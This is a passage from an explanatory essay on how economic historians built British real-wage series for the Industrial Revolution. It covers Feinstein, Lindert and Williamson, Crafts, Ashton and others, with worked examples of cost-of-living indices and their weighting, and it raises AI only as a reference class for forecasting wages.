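# British Real-Wage Series for the Industrial Revolution and Their Use as Evidence About AI

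## What a real-wage series measures

A real-wage series is a set of yearly estimates of how much workers' pay could buy. Economic historians have built many of them for Britain in the Industrial Revolution, the period of early industrialization that began around 1770 and had transformed the country by 1860. The series are now used mainly to judge whether, and how soon, British workers shared in the gains of early industrialization, but they differ considerably. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) compares several estimates for the years 1780 to 1840. Real wages rose by 12 per cent over those sixty years in Charles Feinstein's estimate and by 46.5 per cent in Gregory Clark's. Feinstein's figure amounts to about 0.2 per cent a year, which hardly anyone would have noticed, and Clark's to about 0.6 per cent a year, which is slow by modern standards but noticeable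 over a generation.

If workers did not get the gains, somebody else presumably did. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, blamed industrialists who "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found Engels' account of the period insightful in many respects, and named after him the decades when, by Allen's estimates, British output per worker rose and real wages barely did. The name is now also used outside economic history, as in the title of Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business news site about whether artificial intelligence will bring the pause back. Anyone who predicts pay under AI from pay in industrial Britain is placing industrial Britain in a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to guide the forecast.

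### Collecting and weighting pay

To calculate a real wage, a historian averages recorded pay across occupations, averages recorded prices across the things workers bought, and divides the pay average by the price average. Each step involves choices that historians often cannot settle from the surviving records, and these choices account for much of the difference between 12 and 46.5 per cent.

Money earnings are what workers received in pounds, shillings and pence, before any adjustment for prices. A wage rate is a narrower measure, pay per day or per hour. MeasuringWorth's *Average Earnings*, a glossary entry on a website of historical price and pay data, lists payment in kind, bonuses, commissions, piece-rate pay and overtime as parts of earnings that the contractual wage excludes.

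A day labourer's yearly income also depends on how many days he worked. At 20 pence a day, with 240 pence to the pound, a man earned £20 16s 8d if he worked 250 days and £25, a fifth more, if he worked 300. Historians usually have the day rate and assume the number of days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, regard this as the fundamental problem with estimates of past incomes, and they avoided it by using the pay of workers hired by the year.

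A national wage series has to combine the pay of farm labourers, builders, miners, weavers and servants, usually by weighting each group's pay by the number of people in it. *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010*, the methods paper for Clark's long series, describes how he estimates men's pay in each sector and weights it by the share of men who worked there. In the censuses of 1851 and 1861, about half as many women as men listed an occupation, and women's average wage was about half of men's, so women's total earnings were about a quarter of men's. Clark assumes that this ratio held in every year. From 1820 to 1869, his national wage tracks an index by Feinstein that covers many more sectors. This gives some support to the series for those decades, but the comparison doesn't cover the half-century before 1820, when much of the disputed change took place.

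Occupational weights matter more than usual in a period when whole trades grew and collapsed. Crafts cites counts of 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780, 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Fixing the weights at 1780 treats weaving as a minor trade throughout, while fixing them at 1820 gives it a large share of the average for 1850, when most of the weavers had gone. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the best-known industries of the period, together employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce even in 1851, so a weighted average of British wages mostly reflects pay in other occupations.

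### Prices, budgets and an invented example

A cost-of-living index tracks the price of what working families bought, weighting each item by its share of their spending. It approximates an ideal that Clark's *What Were British Earnings and Prices Then?* defines as the money a consumer would need each year to reach the same standard of living. Nobody can observe a standard of living directly, so historians price a basket of goods.

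The commonest version is the fixed-weight index, also called a Laspeyres index after the German economist Étienne Laspeyres. The historian takes the spending shares of a starting year, multiplies each share by the change in that item's price, and adds up the results:

price index = Σ (starting share of spending × new price ÷ old price)

In an invented economy with two goods, the price of bread rises by 20 per cent over some period, the price of cloth halves, and money earnings rise by 10 per cent. These figures are certain, so the only open question is how much weight to give each good, and the change in real wages depends heavily on that choice.

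| Weight on bread / cloth | Price index (start = 100) | Change in real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 50 = 106 | 110 ÷ 106: up about 4% |
| 60 / 40 | 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 50 = 92 | 110 ÷ 92: up about 20% |
| 40 / 60 | 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 50 = 78 | 110 ÷ 78: up about 41% |

A poor family that spends four-fifths of its income on bread has gained almost nothing, while a better-off family with a 60/40 budget has gained a fifth. The 40/60 row represents a country whose output is mostly cloth, not a family's budget. The gains range from 4 to 41 per cent only because the prices of bread and cloth changed by different proportions. If both had risen by 20 per cent, every row would show the same fall in the real wage.

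The date of the budget matters too. Suppose the 80/20 split came from a survey at the end of the period, when cloth was already cheap. A family that still spends a fifth of its money on cloth at half the old price buys a lot of cloth. Goods that now cost it 100 would have cost 80 ÷ 1.2 + 20 ÷ 0.5, or about 107, at the old prices. For this family the cost of living fell by 6 per cent and the real wage rose by 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent using the starting-year budget. (Economists call an index with end-year weights a Paasche index.) Families tend to buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, so a Laspeyres index usually overstates the rise in the cost of living and understates the real wage. The size of the error depends on how freely families could switch between goods, and a labourer's family could not replace food with cloth.

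### What labour could buy and what labour cost

A historian studying living standards is right to divide money earnings by a cost-of-living index. The result, called the real consumption wage, measures what workers could buy.

A historian who wants to know how the country divided its income between workers and owners needs a different divisor, the GDP deflator. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and the deflator is the average price of that output. The Office for National Statistics (ONS 2023) calls it an "implied price", since there is no single observable price for a unit of GDP. The deflator includes the prices of exports, because the country makes them, but excludes those of imports, even if every household buys them. Consumer prices and the deflator can therefore diverge quickly. In the year to the third quarter of 2022, when imported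 energy became much more expensive, British consumer prices rose by 10.0 per cent and the deflator by about 6.4 per cent.

Money earnings divided by the GDP deflator give the real product wage, which measures the cost of labour relative to the price of what it produces. For a single industry, *Does productivity drive wages?* (2017), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, divides by the price of that industry's own output, but the national debate over the Industrial Revolution uses the deflator for the whole economy. The OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, explains in *productivity wages and the cost of living* that employers care about the product wage and employees about the consumption wage. It was describing the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when productivity had fallen and the product wage had not fallen with it, which squeezed profit margins. The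 consumption wage had fallen even further than productivity because a weaker pound and higher sales tax had raised consumer prices.

Industrial Britain had a similar gap. Cotton cloth was rapidly becoming cheaper and British mills exported a great deal of it, so its falling price lowered the deflator more than it lowered a labourer's cost of living. Crafts cites an index of British export prices relative to import prices that fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Using the same series of money earnings for both calculations, he found that the consumption wage (earnings divided by the cost of living) grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, and the product wage (earnings divided by the deflator) by 0.59 per cent.

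Labour's share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to capital and land. Its connection with the product wage is a matter of arithmetic. Write w for average money earnings, L for the number of workers, p for the GDP deflator and Y for real GDP, which is output with price changes removed. Then

labour's share = wL ÷ pY = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

The term w ÷ p is the real product wage, and Y ÷ L is output per worker, or labour productivity. Labour's share therefore rises when the product wage grows faster than output per worker, and falls when it grows more slowly. The w in the formula has to be annual earnings, because GDP includes what workers produced on every day they worked. A historian can use a day rate only if the number of days worked per year is also known.

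The bread-and-cloth economy shows how using the wrong real wage distorts the estimate of labour's share. Suppose labour's share starts at 60 per cent and output per worker rises by 30 per cent. The product wage, from the 40/60 row, rises by 41 per cent, so labour's share rises to 60 × 1.41 ÷ 1.30, or about 65 per cent. If we instead use the poor family's consumption wage, which rises by only 4 per cent, the same formula gives 48 per cent. Owners of capital and land then appear to have taken a much larger share of income, when in fact their share has fallen. The poor family is still right to feel that it has gained little from growth, since its wage buys only 4 per cent more while output per worker has risen by 30 per cent, but the reason is that bread has become more expensive relative to cloth.

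A chart showing output rising while real wages stay flat is therefore weak evidence about who received the gains. *GDP per capita or Real Wages?*, a paper on pre-industrial Europe, lists three things that can make output per head and real wages diverge for long periods: changes in labour's share, changes in relative prices, as with the bread and cloth, and changes in the supply of labour per head of population. If more people take paid work, or the same people work more days, output per head rises while the daily wage stays the same.

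### Britain from 1770 to 1860

Feinstein's series begins in 1770, a year after Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, and James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Over the following decades spinning moved from cottages into mills, and plentiful cheap yarn at first created more work for weavers, who still used hand looms. Britain was almost continuously at war with France from 1793 to 1815, and the war, poor harvests and fast population growth all affected what wages could buy. The power loom, which Edmund Cartwright first patented in 1785, came into wide use after the wars and destroyed the hand weavers' trade. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and by 1850 trunk lines connected the main cities.

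The machines of the Industrial Revolution took a long time to show in national figures. Crafts estimates that steam power added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Total growth in output per worker was a little under 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, and 0.92 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, so there was not much gain to share before 1830. The slow start also makes real-wage comparisons especially sensitive to the choice of end dates. A comparison that stops in 1830 leaves out most of the growth, and one that begins or ends in a year of wartime prices can make a bad harvest look like a trend. Crafts uses five-year averages of real wages, which reduces the effect of single years.

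Historians who find large early gains for workers are called optimists, and those who find small or late gains are called pessimists. Clark is an optimist. Feinstein and Allen are pessimists, and both used the word in a title: Feinstein's 1998 article is "Pessimism Perpetuated" and Allen's 2007 paper is "Pessimism Preserved". The two camps disagree mostly about the years from 1770 to 1840 and are closer on the period as a whole. On Allen's series, the real consumption wage rose by 55 per cent between 1770 and 1860, but by only 14 per cent between 1770 and 1830. Pessimism about living standards does not imply that capital gained what workers did not. Crafts, for example, divided the money earnings behind Allen's series by the GDP deflator and found that labour's share had changed little.

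## The first wage and price series, 1845 to 1979

### From testimony to wage records

Friedrich Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in German in 1845, after about two years in Manchester and Salford. Using his own observations and contemporary reports, he argued that mill workers earned less and were less healthy than workers before industrialization. The book's most striking figures are for deaths. In Carlisle, 4,738 of every 10,000 children died before the age of five after the mills arrived, compared with 4,408 between 1779 and 1787. Engels had no yearly series of wages and prices.

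For most of the nineteenth century, both sides of the debate over whether industrialization had helped workers had little except testimony to argue from. In 1832 a parliamentary committee under the reformer Michael Sadler published grim evidence about factory children, but even Engels called its report "emphatically partisan". W. H. Hutt, in an essay in Hayek's *Capitalism and the Historians* (1954), used this remark against historians who still relied on the committee's evidence. Koot (2012), in *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution*, notes that few prominent commentators before 1850 thought the machines had done much for ordinary workers. Arnold Toynbee, who made the phrase "industrial revolution" popular in England, took the same view in the 1870s.

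Two statisticians, A. L. Bowley and G. H. Wood, produced the first usable wage series around 1900. Between them they covered farm labour, building, printing, engineering, shipbuilding and textiles, mostly from printed sources. Richardson (1977), in *The Standard of Living Controversy 1790-1840*, traced the sources of Bowley's farm wages. Bowley used the published tours of Arthur Young, a writer on agriculture, for 1767 to 1770; Young again and Frederick Eden's survey of the poor for 1795; and parliamentary inquiries for 1824 and 1833. He added observations for 1837 and 1850. He had no observations between 1795 and 1824, the years of war inflation and post-war slump.

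The observations were rough. The informants were magistrates, clergymen, landlords and gentleman farmers, and Bowley complained that they often gave the highest wage as the average and ignored lost time. Returns from Kent in 1824 listed rates from 9s. to 21s. a week for a single parish without recording how long each rate lasted. Harvest pay was far above winter pay, and the harvest could take from three to seven weeks.

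Historians still use these figures because nobody has assembled a comparable national record from better sources. Even Charles Feinstein's 1998 index, as Koot points out, rests partly on Bowley and Wood. Two later indices may therefore agree about money wages only because they use the same source. Farm workers made up 36 per cent of the labour force in 1801 and 22 per cent in 1841, so a mistake in their wages affects any national average.

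### Silberling's prices and Clapham's optimism

Converting Bowley's figures into real wages required a price index, which the American economist Norman Silberling supplied in 1923. He took the prices of fifteen commodities, including wheat, beef, sugar, raw cotton, leather and coal, from wholesale price lists printed weekly for London merchants. He weighted them using three sets of household budgets: those of 19 families in the Manchester cotton district in 1836 and 1841, some well-paid artisans, and East End households of the late 1880s. He set 1790 prices at 100.

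J. H. Clapham put the two series together in 1926, in the first volume of *An Economic History of Modern Britain*. He wanted to dispose of the "legend that everything was getting worse for the working man". Richardson worked out the gains that Clapham's figures imply. In 1840 farm wages stood at 150 and prices at 121, so the real wage had risen by 24 per cent since 1790. In 1850 wages stood at 130 and prices at 83, a gain of 57 per cent since 1790. More than half of the sixty-year improvement came in the last ten years, when money wages fell by 13 per cent and prices by 31 per cent.

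Clapham thought that a rural labouring family in 1824 was on average "probably a trifle better" off than in 1794, if work was equally regular, but that in some important areas it was definitely worse off. In 1930 the historian J. L. Hammond attacked Clapham's average wage, which had risen by 1s. 11d. a week. Clapham had added up the county wages and divided by the number of counties, so a county with few labourers counted as much as one with many. Hammond found that 60 per cent of farm labourers lived in counties where the wage was below this average. The error affected the trend as well as the level, because most of the increase had come in the industrial counties north of the Trent, while wages in Suffolk and Dorset had fallen. Clapham conceded the point in his second edition.

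### Ashton's case against the price series

The most damaging criticism of Silberling's index came from Ashton (1949), an optimist. He began *The Standard of Life of the Workers in England, 1790–1830*, an article that Hayek reprinted alongside Hutt's, by saying he believed that conditions had improved, at least after 1820, and that the factories had helped. Ashton thought further research was unlikely to upset Bowley and Wood's work on wages, but he objected to Silberling's prices.

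Silberling used wholesale prices for goods such as wheat and raw cotton, not the shop prices of the bread and shirts that families bought. His index tracks the cost of living only if shop prices moved at about the same time as wholesale prices and the gap between them stayed constant. Ashton found that the price of raw cotton fluctuated considerably more than the price of cotton cloth. Silberling also removed customs duties, which were a large and, until the 1840s, growing share of what people paid for imported goods. Leaving out a rising tax understates the rise in the cost of living and so overstates real-wage growth.

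Silberling's weights also implied an odd consumer. He paid no rent, drank no beer and ate no potatoes, but ate a good deal of beef and mutton, a diet Ashton mocked. Richardson later showed that this diet fitted farm labourers badly. In Kent, bread took 48 per cent of labourers' spending on food and drink before the French wars and 74 per cent in 1812, when its price had tripled. Silberling gave wheat 36 per cent. Giving bread too small a weight understates both how much wartime prices hurt the poor and how much they benefited when bread became cheaper after the war. The error therefore distorts the timing of gains and losses more predictably than it distorts the total change over fifty years.

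Elizabeth Gilboy's index, one of two American series from 1936, gave cereals half the weight, which Ashton thought more realistic, but it used the prices that hospitals, schools and government departments paid under contract, mostly in London. Contract prices could stay the same for decades while market prices changed. *The Social Consequences of Urban Industrialization, ca. 1770-1840* (Munro, 2013) tabulates Gilboy's results. Between the first decade of the eighteenth century and the 1780s, money wages rose by 15 per cent in London and by 116 per cent in Lancashire. Dividing both by one cost-of-living index, which rose by 31 per cent, gives a 12 per cent fall in London's real wage and a 65 per cent rise in Lancashire's, although nobody had measured what Lancashire families paid for foods such as oatmeal.

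Rufus Tucker tracked the real wages of London building workers from 1729 to 1935 and changed the basket as new goods came into use. This avoided applying an eighteenth-century basket to Victorian spending, but it did not capture the benefit of having more goods to choose from. The economist Colin Clark used Tucker's figures to argue that real income had fallen to "an Asiatic standard" by 1800. Ashton replied that this standard included tea and sugar, which London artisans of the seventeenth century had hardly known.

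Ashton wanted many short local indices built from retail prices, and he made three for the Lancashire cotton district. The first used a diary in which William Rowbottom of Oldham recorded shop prices. With spring 1791 at 100, the cost of a poor family's diet reached 253 in January 1801 and fell to 124 by October. The other two covered Manchester and nearby towns between 1810 and 1831. Together, the three indices suggest that the same food cost about 15 per cent more in 1831 than in 1791. Any improvement in living standards therefore had to come from higher money wages or from cheaper clothing and other goods outside the diet. Ashton guessed that more workers gained than did not, but he put farm labourers and handloom weavers among the losers. No series then available could test his guess about the numbers.

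His objection to contract prices was weaker than his objection to wholesale prices. Institutions bought finished goods, and the prices they paid could still show the trend if they rose and fell with shop prices. The historian William Woodruff made this argument in 1956, and Feinstein answered the objection again in the 1990s. Richardson harshly criticized the London institutions' prices but took his own from the accounts of parish workhouses, which bought bread, cheese, candles and shoes from local suppliers.

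### Seven centuries of builders' pay

Unlike Ashton, Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins built a very long series, the longest of all. In 1955 they published the day wages of building craftsmen and labourers in southern England over seven centuries, and in 1956 they divided those wages by the price of a basket of food, drink, fuel and cloth. Building suited a long series because the work changed slowly and colleges and other institutions kept accounts of what they paid for it. The prices also came largely from institutional records.

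They kept the basket's proportions fixed throughout, so their index tends to overstate price rises, as other fixed-weight indices do. The Economic History Society's *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869* compares several later price indices and finds surprisingly little disagreement until the late eighteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution was getting under way. Before then, most of what ordinary households bought came from farms, and farm prices tended to move together, so the choice of weights made little difference.

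Phelps Brown and Hopkins warned that they had daily wage rates but did not know how many days builders worked in a year. One later conversion to annual pay, reproduced by Munro, assumes 312 days, or six days a week with no holidays, illness or slack periods. Historians have since tried to estimate the working year directly. The series also covers only one trade in one part of the country, and machinery had little effect on the builders' work.

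### Hobsbawm, Hartwell and Thompson

By the late 1950s some historians had stopped expecting a wage index to settle the question. Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist, argued in 1957 that the wage and price records were too poor to support the optimists, and turned to mortality, unemployment and consumption. A wage index that assumes regular work leaves out unemployment, which was high in some industrial towns in bad years. To measure consumption, Hobsbawm used the number of animals sold at Smithfield, London's main livestock market, which had grown more slowly than the city's population. R. M. Hartwell, his conservative opponent, replied in 1961 that Smithfield was not London's only source of meat.

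Hartwell argued mainly from national income. He reasoned that income per head had risen between 1800 and 1850 and that its distribution had not moved against the workers. Prices had also fallen after 1815 while money wages had stayed constant. He concluded that the real wages of most English workers must have risen.

In 1963 Hobsbawm called the step about distribution unverified and improbable. He reasoned that a country beginning to industrialize has to invest more, and that giving the rich a larger share of income is one way to produce the savings. Hartwell answered that capital had not accumulated at the expense of consumption, because income per head was growing. Both positions were coherent, but neither man had a measured series for labour's share of income, on which Hartwell's conclusion depended. The argument from constant money wages also left out the handloom weavers and others whose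 pay had collapsed.

In 1966 J. E. Williams tried to fill the gap with estimates of private consumption per head. By his figures, consumption did not exceed its eighteenth-century peak of £12 until 1821 and did not improve substantially until after 1841. Williams argued that if the average person consumed no more between 1811 and 1821 than in 1751, workers could have consumed more only if others consumed less, and he found no evidence of such a transfer. The arithmetic is sound and gives the pessimists a strong case for the years before 1821, but the argument relies on poor early estimates of national income, which later historians revised.

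Some of Hobsbawm's fellow Marxists thought he had argued on the wrong terms. In a review of Hobsbawm's essays, *Labouring Men*, Stedman Jones remarked that Hobsbawm had often felt obliged to argue a Marxist case in the language of his opponents. E. P. Thompson declined to do so in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). He accepted that average material standards had probably risen slightly by 1840, but held that many people had lived through the change as a catastrophe. In his account, the bitterest conflicts of the period were about customary rights, independence, justice and security, none of which a cost-of-living index includes. A weaver who moved into a mill for higher pay might resent losing control over his day more than he valued the money. Thompson's objection does not show that the wage figures are wrong, but it does mean that rising real wages cannot by themselves show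 that workers were wrong to protest.

### The choice of dates

In 1974 Michael Flinn compared the published wage and price series. He found little sustained change in real wages before the last years of the French wars, a marked improvement in the decade or so after about 1813, and slower progress from the mid-1820s. In 1979 G. N. von Tunzelmann repeated the comparison with more elaborate statistics. He found that the result for 1750 to 1850 depended heavily on which wage series was paired with which price series. Some pairings showed hardly any gain and others a very large one.

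The builders' series shows how much the starting date matters, even with the same data. In the five-year averages given by Munro, the index (1810–19 average = 100) reaches 143.5 in 1845–49.

| Starting period | Real wage at start | Change by 1845–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–74 | 99.8 | up 44% |
| 1775–79 | 120.6 | up 19% |
| 1790–94 | 108.7 | up 32% |
| 1800–04 | 77.1 | up 86% |
| 1820–24 | 136.0 | up 6% |

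Hobsbawm's period began in 1790 and Hartwell's in 1800. On this one series, the later start raises the gain from 32 to 86 per cent, because the first years of the century had near-famine prices. Moving the start from the early to the late 1770s more than halves the gain, mainly because builders got a pay rise in between.

The choice of price index can matter just as much. Farm pay divided by the cost of the Phelps Brown and Hopkins basket rose by 5 per cent between 1790–94 and 1845–49, whereas Clapham's figures imply a rise of 57 per cent by 1850. The basket cost 24 per cent more in 1845–49 than in 1790–94, while Silberling's index was 17 per cent lower in 1850 than in 1790. Some of the difference comes from comparing five-year averages with a single year of low prices.

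The builders' figures also show Flinn's decade of improvement, with real wages rising by 48 per cent between 1810–14 and 1820–24. Multiplying the real wage by the price index gives the money wage, which was almost exactly the same in both periods. The whole gain came from a 32 per cent fall in prices as the war economy wound down, and only builders who could still find work benefited.

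## Lindert and Williamson's large gains and Feinstein's small ones, 1983 to 1998

Von Tunzelmann's comparison left historians with several old wage and price series and a different answer for each pairing. In *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983), the American economists Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson built new wage and price series. They combined new records of pay, new estimates of how many men worked in each occupation, and a cost-of-living index that included rent. They concluded that adult men's real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Koot notes that this gain was larger than earlier optimistic studies had found. Lindert and Williamson rejected the pessimists' position and proposed that historians turn to studying inequality and whether Britain could have done better.

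In 1998 Feinstein answered Lindert and Williamson in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, estimating that real earnings had risen by little more than a third in seventy years. He had made new estimates of both pay and prices, but his pay estimates were close to theirs, so they disagreed mainly about how far the cost of living had fallen after the French wars.

### Pay in eighteen occupations

Lindert and Williamson estimated what men in eighteen occupations in England and Wales earned in a full year's work for ten benchmark years between 1755 and 1851. Munro reproduces their tables. A farm labourer earned about £21 in 1781, £42 in 1810 and £29 in 1851. A cotton spinner earned £42, £78 and £59 in the same years, and a building craftsman £36, £66 and £66.

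Lindert and Williamson sorted manual workers into three groups: farm labourers, a "middle group" of low-skilled workers outside farming, such as porters and colliers, and skilled artisans, whom historians sometimes call the labour aristocracy. Farm labourers made up roughly the bottom two-fifths of earners. Together, the three groups were the "blue-collar" workers whose living standards historians had debated since Engels. Clerks, clergymen, lawyers, surgeons, schoolmasters and engineers formed a white-collar group.

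The figures leave out women, the self-employed and the permanently unemployed. The list of occupations includes cotton spinners but no handloom weavers. Lindert and Williamson had little evidence on the earning power of women and children, but argued that it had "marched roughly in step" with the real wage of unskilled men, because the groups competed for the same work. That is a reasonable guess for farm and general labour, but less convincing for women who spun at home, since machines took over their work without replacing unskilled men.

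The white-collar figures are the least secure. Average earnings for solicitors and barristers rise from £522.50 in 1827 to £1,837.50 in 1851. Lindert and Williamson's averages imply that about one worker in nine was white-collar in 1851, but this group accounts for slightly more than half of the rise in average money pay since 1781. Including it raises the gain in real earnings between 1781 and 1851 from 99 per cent, the blue-collar figure, to 155 per cent. In 1988 Feinstein rejected Williamson's claim that pay had become much more unequal in the first half of the century. His own series covers only manual workers, so the blue-collar figure is the one to compare with it.

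Lindert and Williamson's results for the years before 1815 fit the pessimist view, since they show no gain in blue-collar real earnings. With 1851 set at 100, the index stood at 56.5 in 1755, 50.2 in 1781 and 50.0 in 1810. It then rose to 55.7 in 1819, 69.3 in 1827 and 84.4 in 1835. Common labourers had gained on better-paid workers in the later eighteenth century, but *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution* reports that the gap between higher and lower pay "widened dramatically" after 1815.

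| Group | Money earnings, 1819–51 | Real earnings, 1819–51 | Real earnings, 1781–1851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labourers | down 26% | up 36% | up 64% |
| Middle group | up 1% | up 84% | up 116% |
| Artisans | up 9% | up 99% | up 107% |
| All blue-collar | down 2% | up 80% | up 99% |
| White-collar | up 97% | up 260% | up 350% |

Only artisans' real earnings came close to doubling between 1819 and 1851. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* reports that blue-collar real wages doubled over that period, but it uses the 1781 index figure, 50.19, for 1819.

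### A gain made entirely of falling prices

The average blue-collar worker earned slightly less money in 1851 than in 1819, but his real earnings rose by 80 per cent because Lindert and Williamson's cost-of-living index fell by 45 per cent. A farm labourer's money earnings fell by a quarter, from £39 to £29, yet his real earnings rose by 36 per cent. If the index overstated the fall in prices, it also overstated these gains, and the wage data could not be used to correct the error.

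The index was also sensitive to single years. Prices in 1819 were still high, and by 1822 they had fallen by 24 per cent. For the end of the period, Lindert and Williamson divided pay in 1851 by prices in 1850, the cheapest year in their index. If we replace the price of 1819 with the average for 1817 to 1821 and the price of 1850 with the average for 1846 to 1850, but leave the pay figures unchanged, the gain drops from 80 to about 55 per cent. The later average includes 1847, when food was very expensive, so 55 per cent may be too low, but the choice of years accounts for part of the near-doubling.

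Output growth also casts doubt on the large real-wage gains. In Nick Crafts's much later estimates, British output per worker rose by only about a quarter between 1819 and 1851. Falling export prices held down the GDP deflator for at least part of the period, so real wages could hardly have outgrown output per worker by so much unless labour's share of income rose steeply. If it did not, the cost-of-living index overstated the fall in prices.

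Lindert and Williamson knew that their results depended heavily on prices, so they tested sixteen versions of their price index. They preferred one that used the spending pattern of southern townspeople, the prices of exported cloth, and cottage rents from Trentham in Staffordshire. With this version, blue-collar real earnings rose by 99 per cent between 1781 and 1851. The most pessimistic version gave a rise of 62 per cent and the most optimistic 154 per cent.

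The pessimistic version used northern urban budgets and replaced export cloth prices with the prices institutions had paid for clothing, taken from Rufus Tucker's work on London. The optimistic version used northern rural budgets, kept the export prices and left out rent. Lindert and Williamson considered both extremes unrealistic, but the same pay records could yield gains of 62 or 154 per cent depending on how they treated clothing, rent and the family budget.

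Lindert and Williamson then asked whether other changes had cancelled the gain. They calculated that fewer than 9.4 per cent of workers had been unemployed in the worst two years of the 1840s, and subtracted 7.4 percentage points from the blue-collar gain as an upper limit for the rise in unemployment since 1781. They also subtracted up to 3.3 points for the higher cost of living in towns and up to 2.5 for dirt, crowding and other unpleasant features of industrial cities. This left a gain of at least 86 per cent.

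Their small allowance for city life was based partly on evidence from migration. Unskilled workers in Manchester earned at least 65 per cent more than common labourers in East Anglia, and people kept moving from the countryside to the towns. Someone who moves for higher pay presumably expects to be better off overall. But migration is weak evidence about how bad town life was. A labourer might also have moved because there was no work in his village, and a child born in Manchester had not chosen to live there.

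### Crafts and the price of clothes

Crafts (1985), in *English Workers' Real Wages During the Industrial Revolution*, found the weak point in Lindert and Williamson's work but accepted much of it. He noted that their money wages for unskilled workers were very similar to those of Bowley and of Phelps Brown and Hopkins. He also found that replacing the wholesale prices they had collected with the prices paid by institutions such as Greenwich Hospital made little difference. This was useful to learn because Ashton had dismissed both kinds of price.

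Crafts had also examined Ashton's objection that a single index could not describe the whole country. Poor-relief records from 1843 suggested that provisions cost only about 10 per cent more in the most expensive region than in the cheapest. Rents varied much more. A national food index was therefore less misleading than Ashton had feared, at least by the 1840s, but rents from one Staffordshire village were a poor guide to rents in London or Manchester.

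His main criticism concerned clothing. Lindert and Williamson took a convenient yearly price for cloth from export records, but mechanization had made cotton cloth cheaper much faster than most of the other things workers bought. Treating it as typical of all clothing, or giving clothing too large a share of the budget, would make the cost of living appear to fall too fast. To check how much workers spent on clothes, Crafts used sources that included David Davies's *The Case of Labourers in Husbandry* (1795) and a medical inquiry for the Privy Council, published in 1864. To check the price, he worked out how much cloth of different kinds people in Britain had bought and looked for the price of one closely specified type of cotton cloth.

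The last check matters because the average price per yard would fall if exporters sold more thin, cheap cloth each year, even if no particular cloth had become cheaper. A price series for one specified cloth avoids this problem, but only one continuous and authoritative series of that kind existed.

Lindert and Williamson revised their index in reply to Crafts. According to Koot, the revision cut the average gain between 1819 and 1851 from 84 to 62 per cent. The original 84 per cent matches their figure for the middle group; their figure for all blue-collar workers was 80. Because money earnings were almost flat, a gain of 84 per cent requires prices to fall by about 46 per cent, and a gain of 62 per cent requires about 38. Reducing the fall in prices by eight percentage points therefore removed about a quarter of the gain. Real wages still rose substantially on the revised figures, so Crafts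 weakened the optimists' case without overturning it.

Evidence on consumption was mixed. Feinstein had earlier estimated that consumption per person grew little between 1760 and 1820 and rapidly afterwards, which matched Lindert and Williamson's timing. But consumption per person covers every class, so it could have risen quickly while manual workers gained little. In 1988 Joel Mokyr pointed out that consumption of tea and sugar per person had not risen along with real wages. Both were small luxuries that most families wanted, so workers who could afford almost twice as much would surely have bought more of them. He suggested that workers outside the wage data, such as the self-employed and people who worked at home, might have lost enough to cancel the wage earners' gains. The evidence would also fit if wage earners had gained less than Lindert and Williamson thought.

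### How Feinstein measured pay

Feinstein's index covers male and female manual workers in Great Britain from 1770 to the early 1880s. He first estimated how many men and how many women worked in each occupation at ten-year intervals from 1771 to 1881. He then estimated how earnings changed each year in more than twenty occupations and industries, which together employed about 80 per cent of British wage earners. He averaged these estimates, weighting them by the employment figures.

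Because the weights changed over time, average earnings could rise even when no occupation's pay did. If a labourer left a farm that paid £29 a year for a job that paid £45, the average went up. This is appropriate in an index of what the working class earned, but the index doesn't show what happened to people who stayed in the same trade. Lindert and Williamson had estimated that moves between occupations contributed less than 5.3 points of their 99 per cent gain, so such moves cannot account for much of either result.

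Feinstein compared his index of money earnings with Williamson's and found little to dispute. Other series confirm that money earnings were not the main source of the disagreement. In Lindert and Williamson's series, blue-collar money earnings fell by 2 per cent between 1819 and 1851. Over the same years, they rose by 3 per cent for Phelps Brown and Hopkins's building labourers and fell by 3 per cent for Tucker's London artisans.

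Some of this agreement may come from a shared reliance on Bowley, but Clark's national wage series in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* also follows Feinstein's after 1820. Clark was the leading optimist in the next round of the debate, so he and Feinstein agreed fairly well about what workers were paid despite their opposite views of living standards.

### How Feinstein measured prices

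Feinstein's cost-of-living index covers twelve kinds of food, beer, coal, candles, clothing, footwear and rent. He drew up three sets of budget weights for successive periods and linked them. In a linked index, the historian tracks the price of one basket up to a joining year and of a new basket from that year on, then multiplies the two changes together. If the price of the first basket rises 20 per cent and the price of the second then falls 10 per cent, the index goes from 100 to 120 and then to 120 × 0.9 = 108. With linking, the historian need not assume that a family in 1850 bought the same things as one in 1790.

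Feinstein then compared his index with Lindert and Williamson's over the years of falling prices, from 1810/14 to 1849/51. (A slash marks an average over the years it joins.) Their index fell by 51.0 per cent, or 1.9 per cent a year, and his by 37.4 per cent, or 1.2 per cent a year. The yearly figures they published in 1983 give a fall of about 54 per cent, so Feinstein was probably using a revised version.

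To find the source of the difference, Feinstein converted Lindert and Williamson's index into his own one step at a time. The last column of the table shows how much each price fall would have raised real wages if money earnings had stayed the same.

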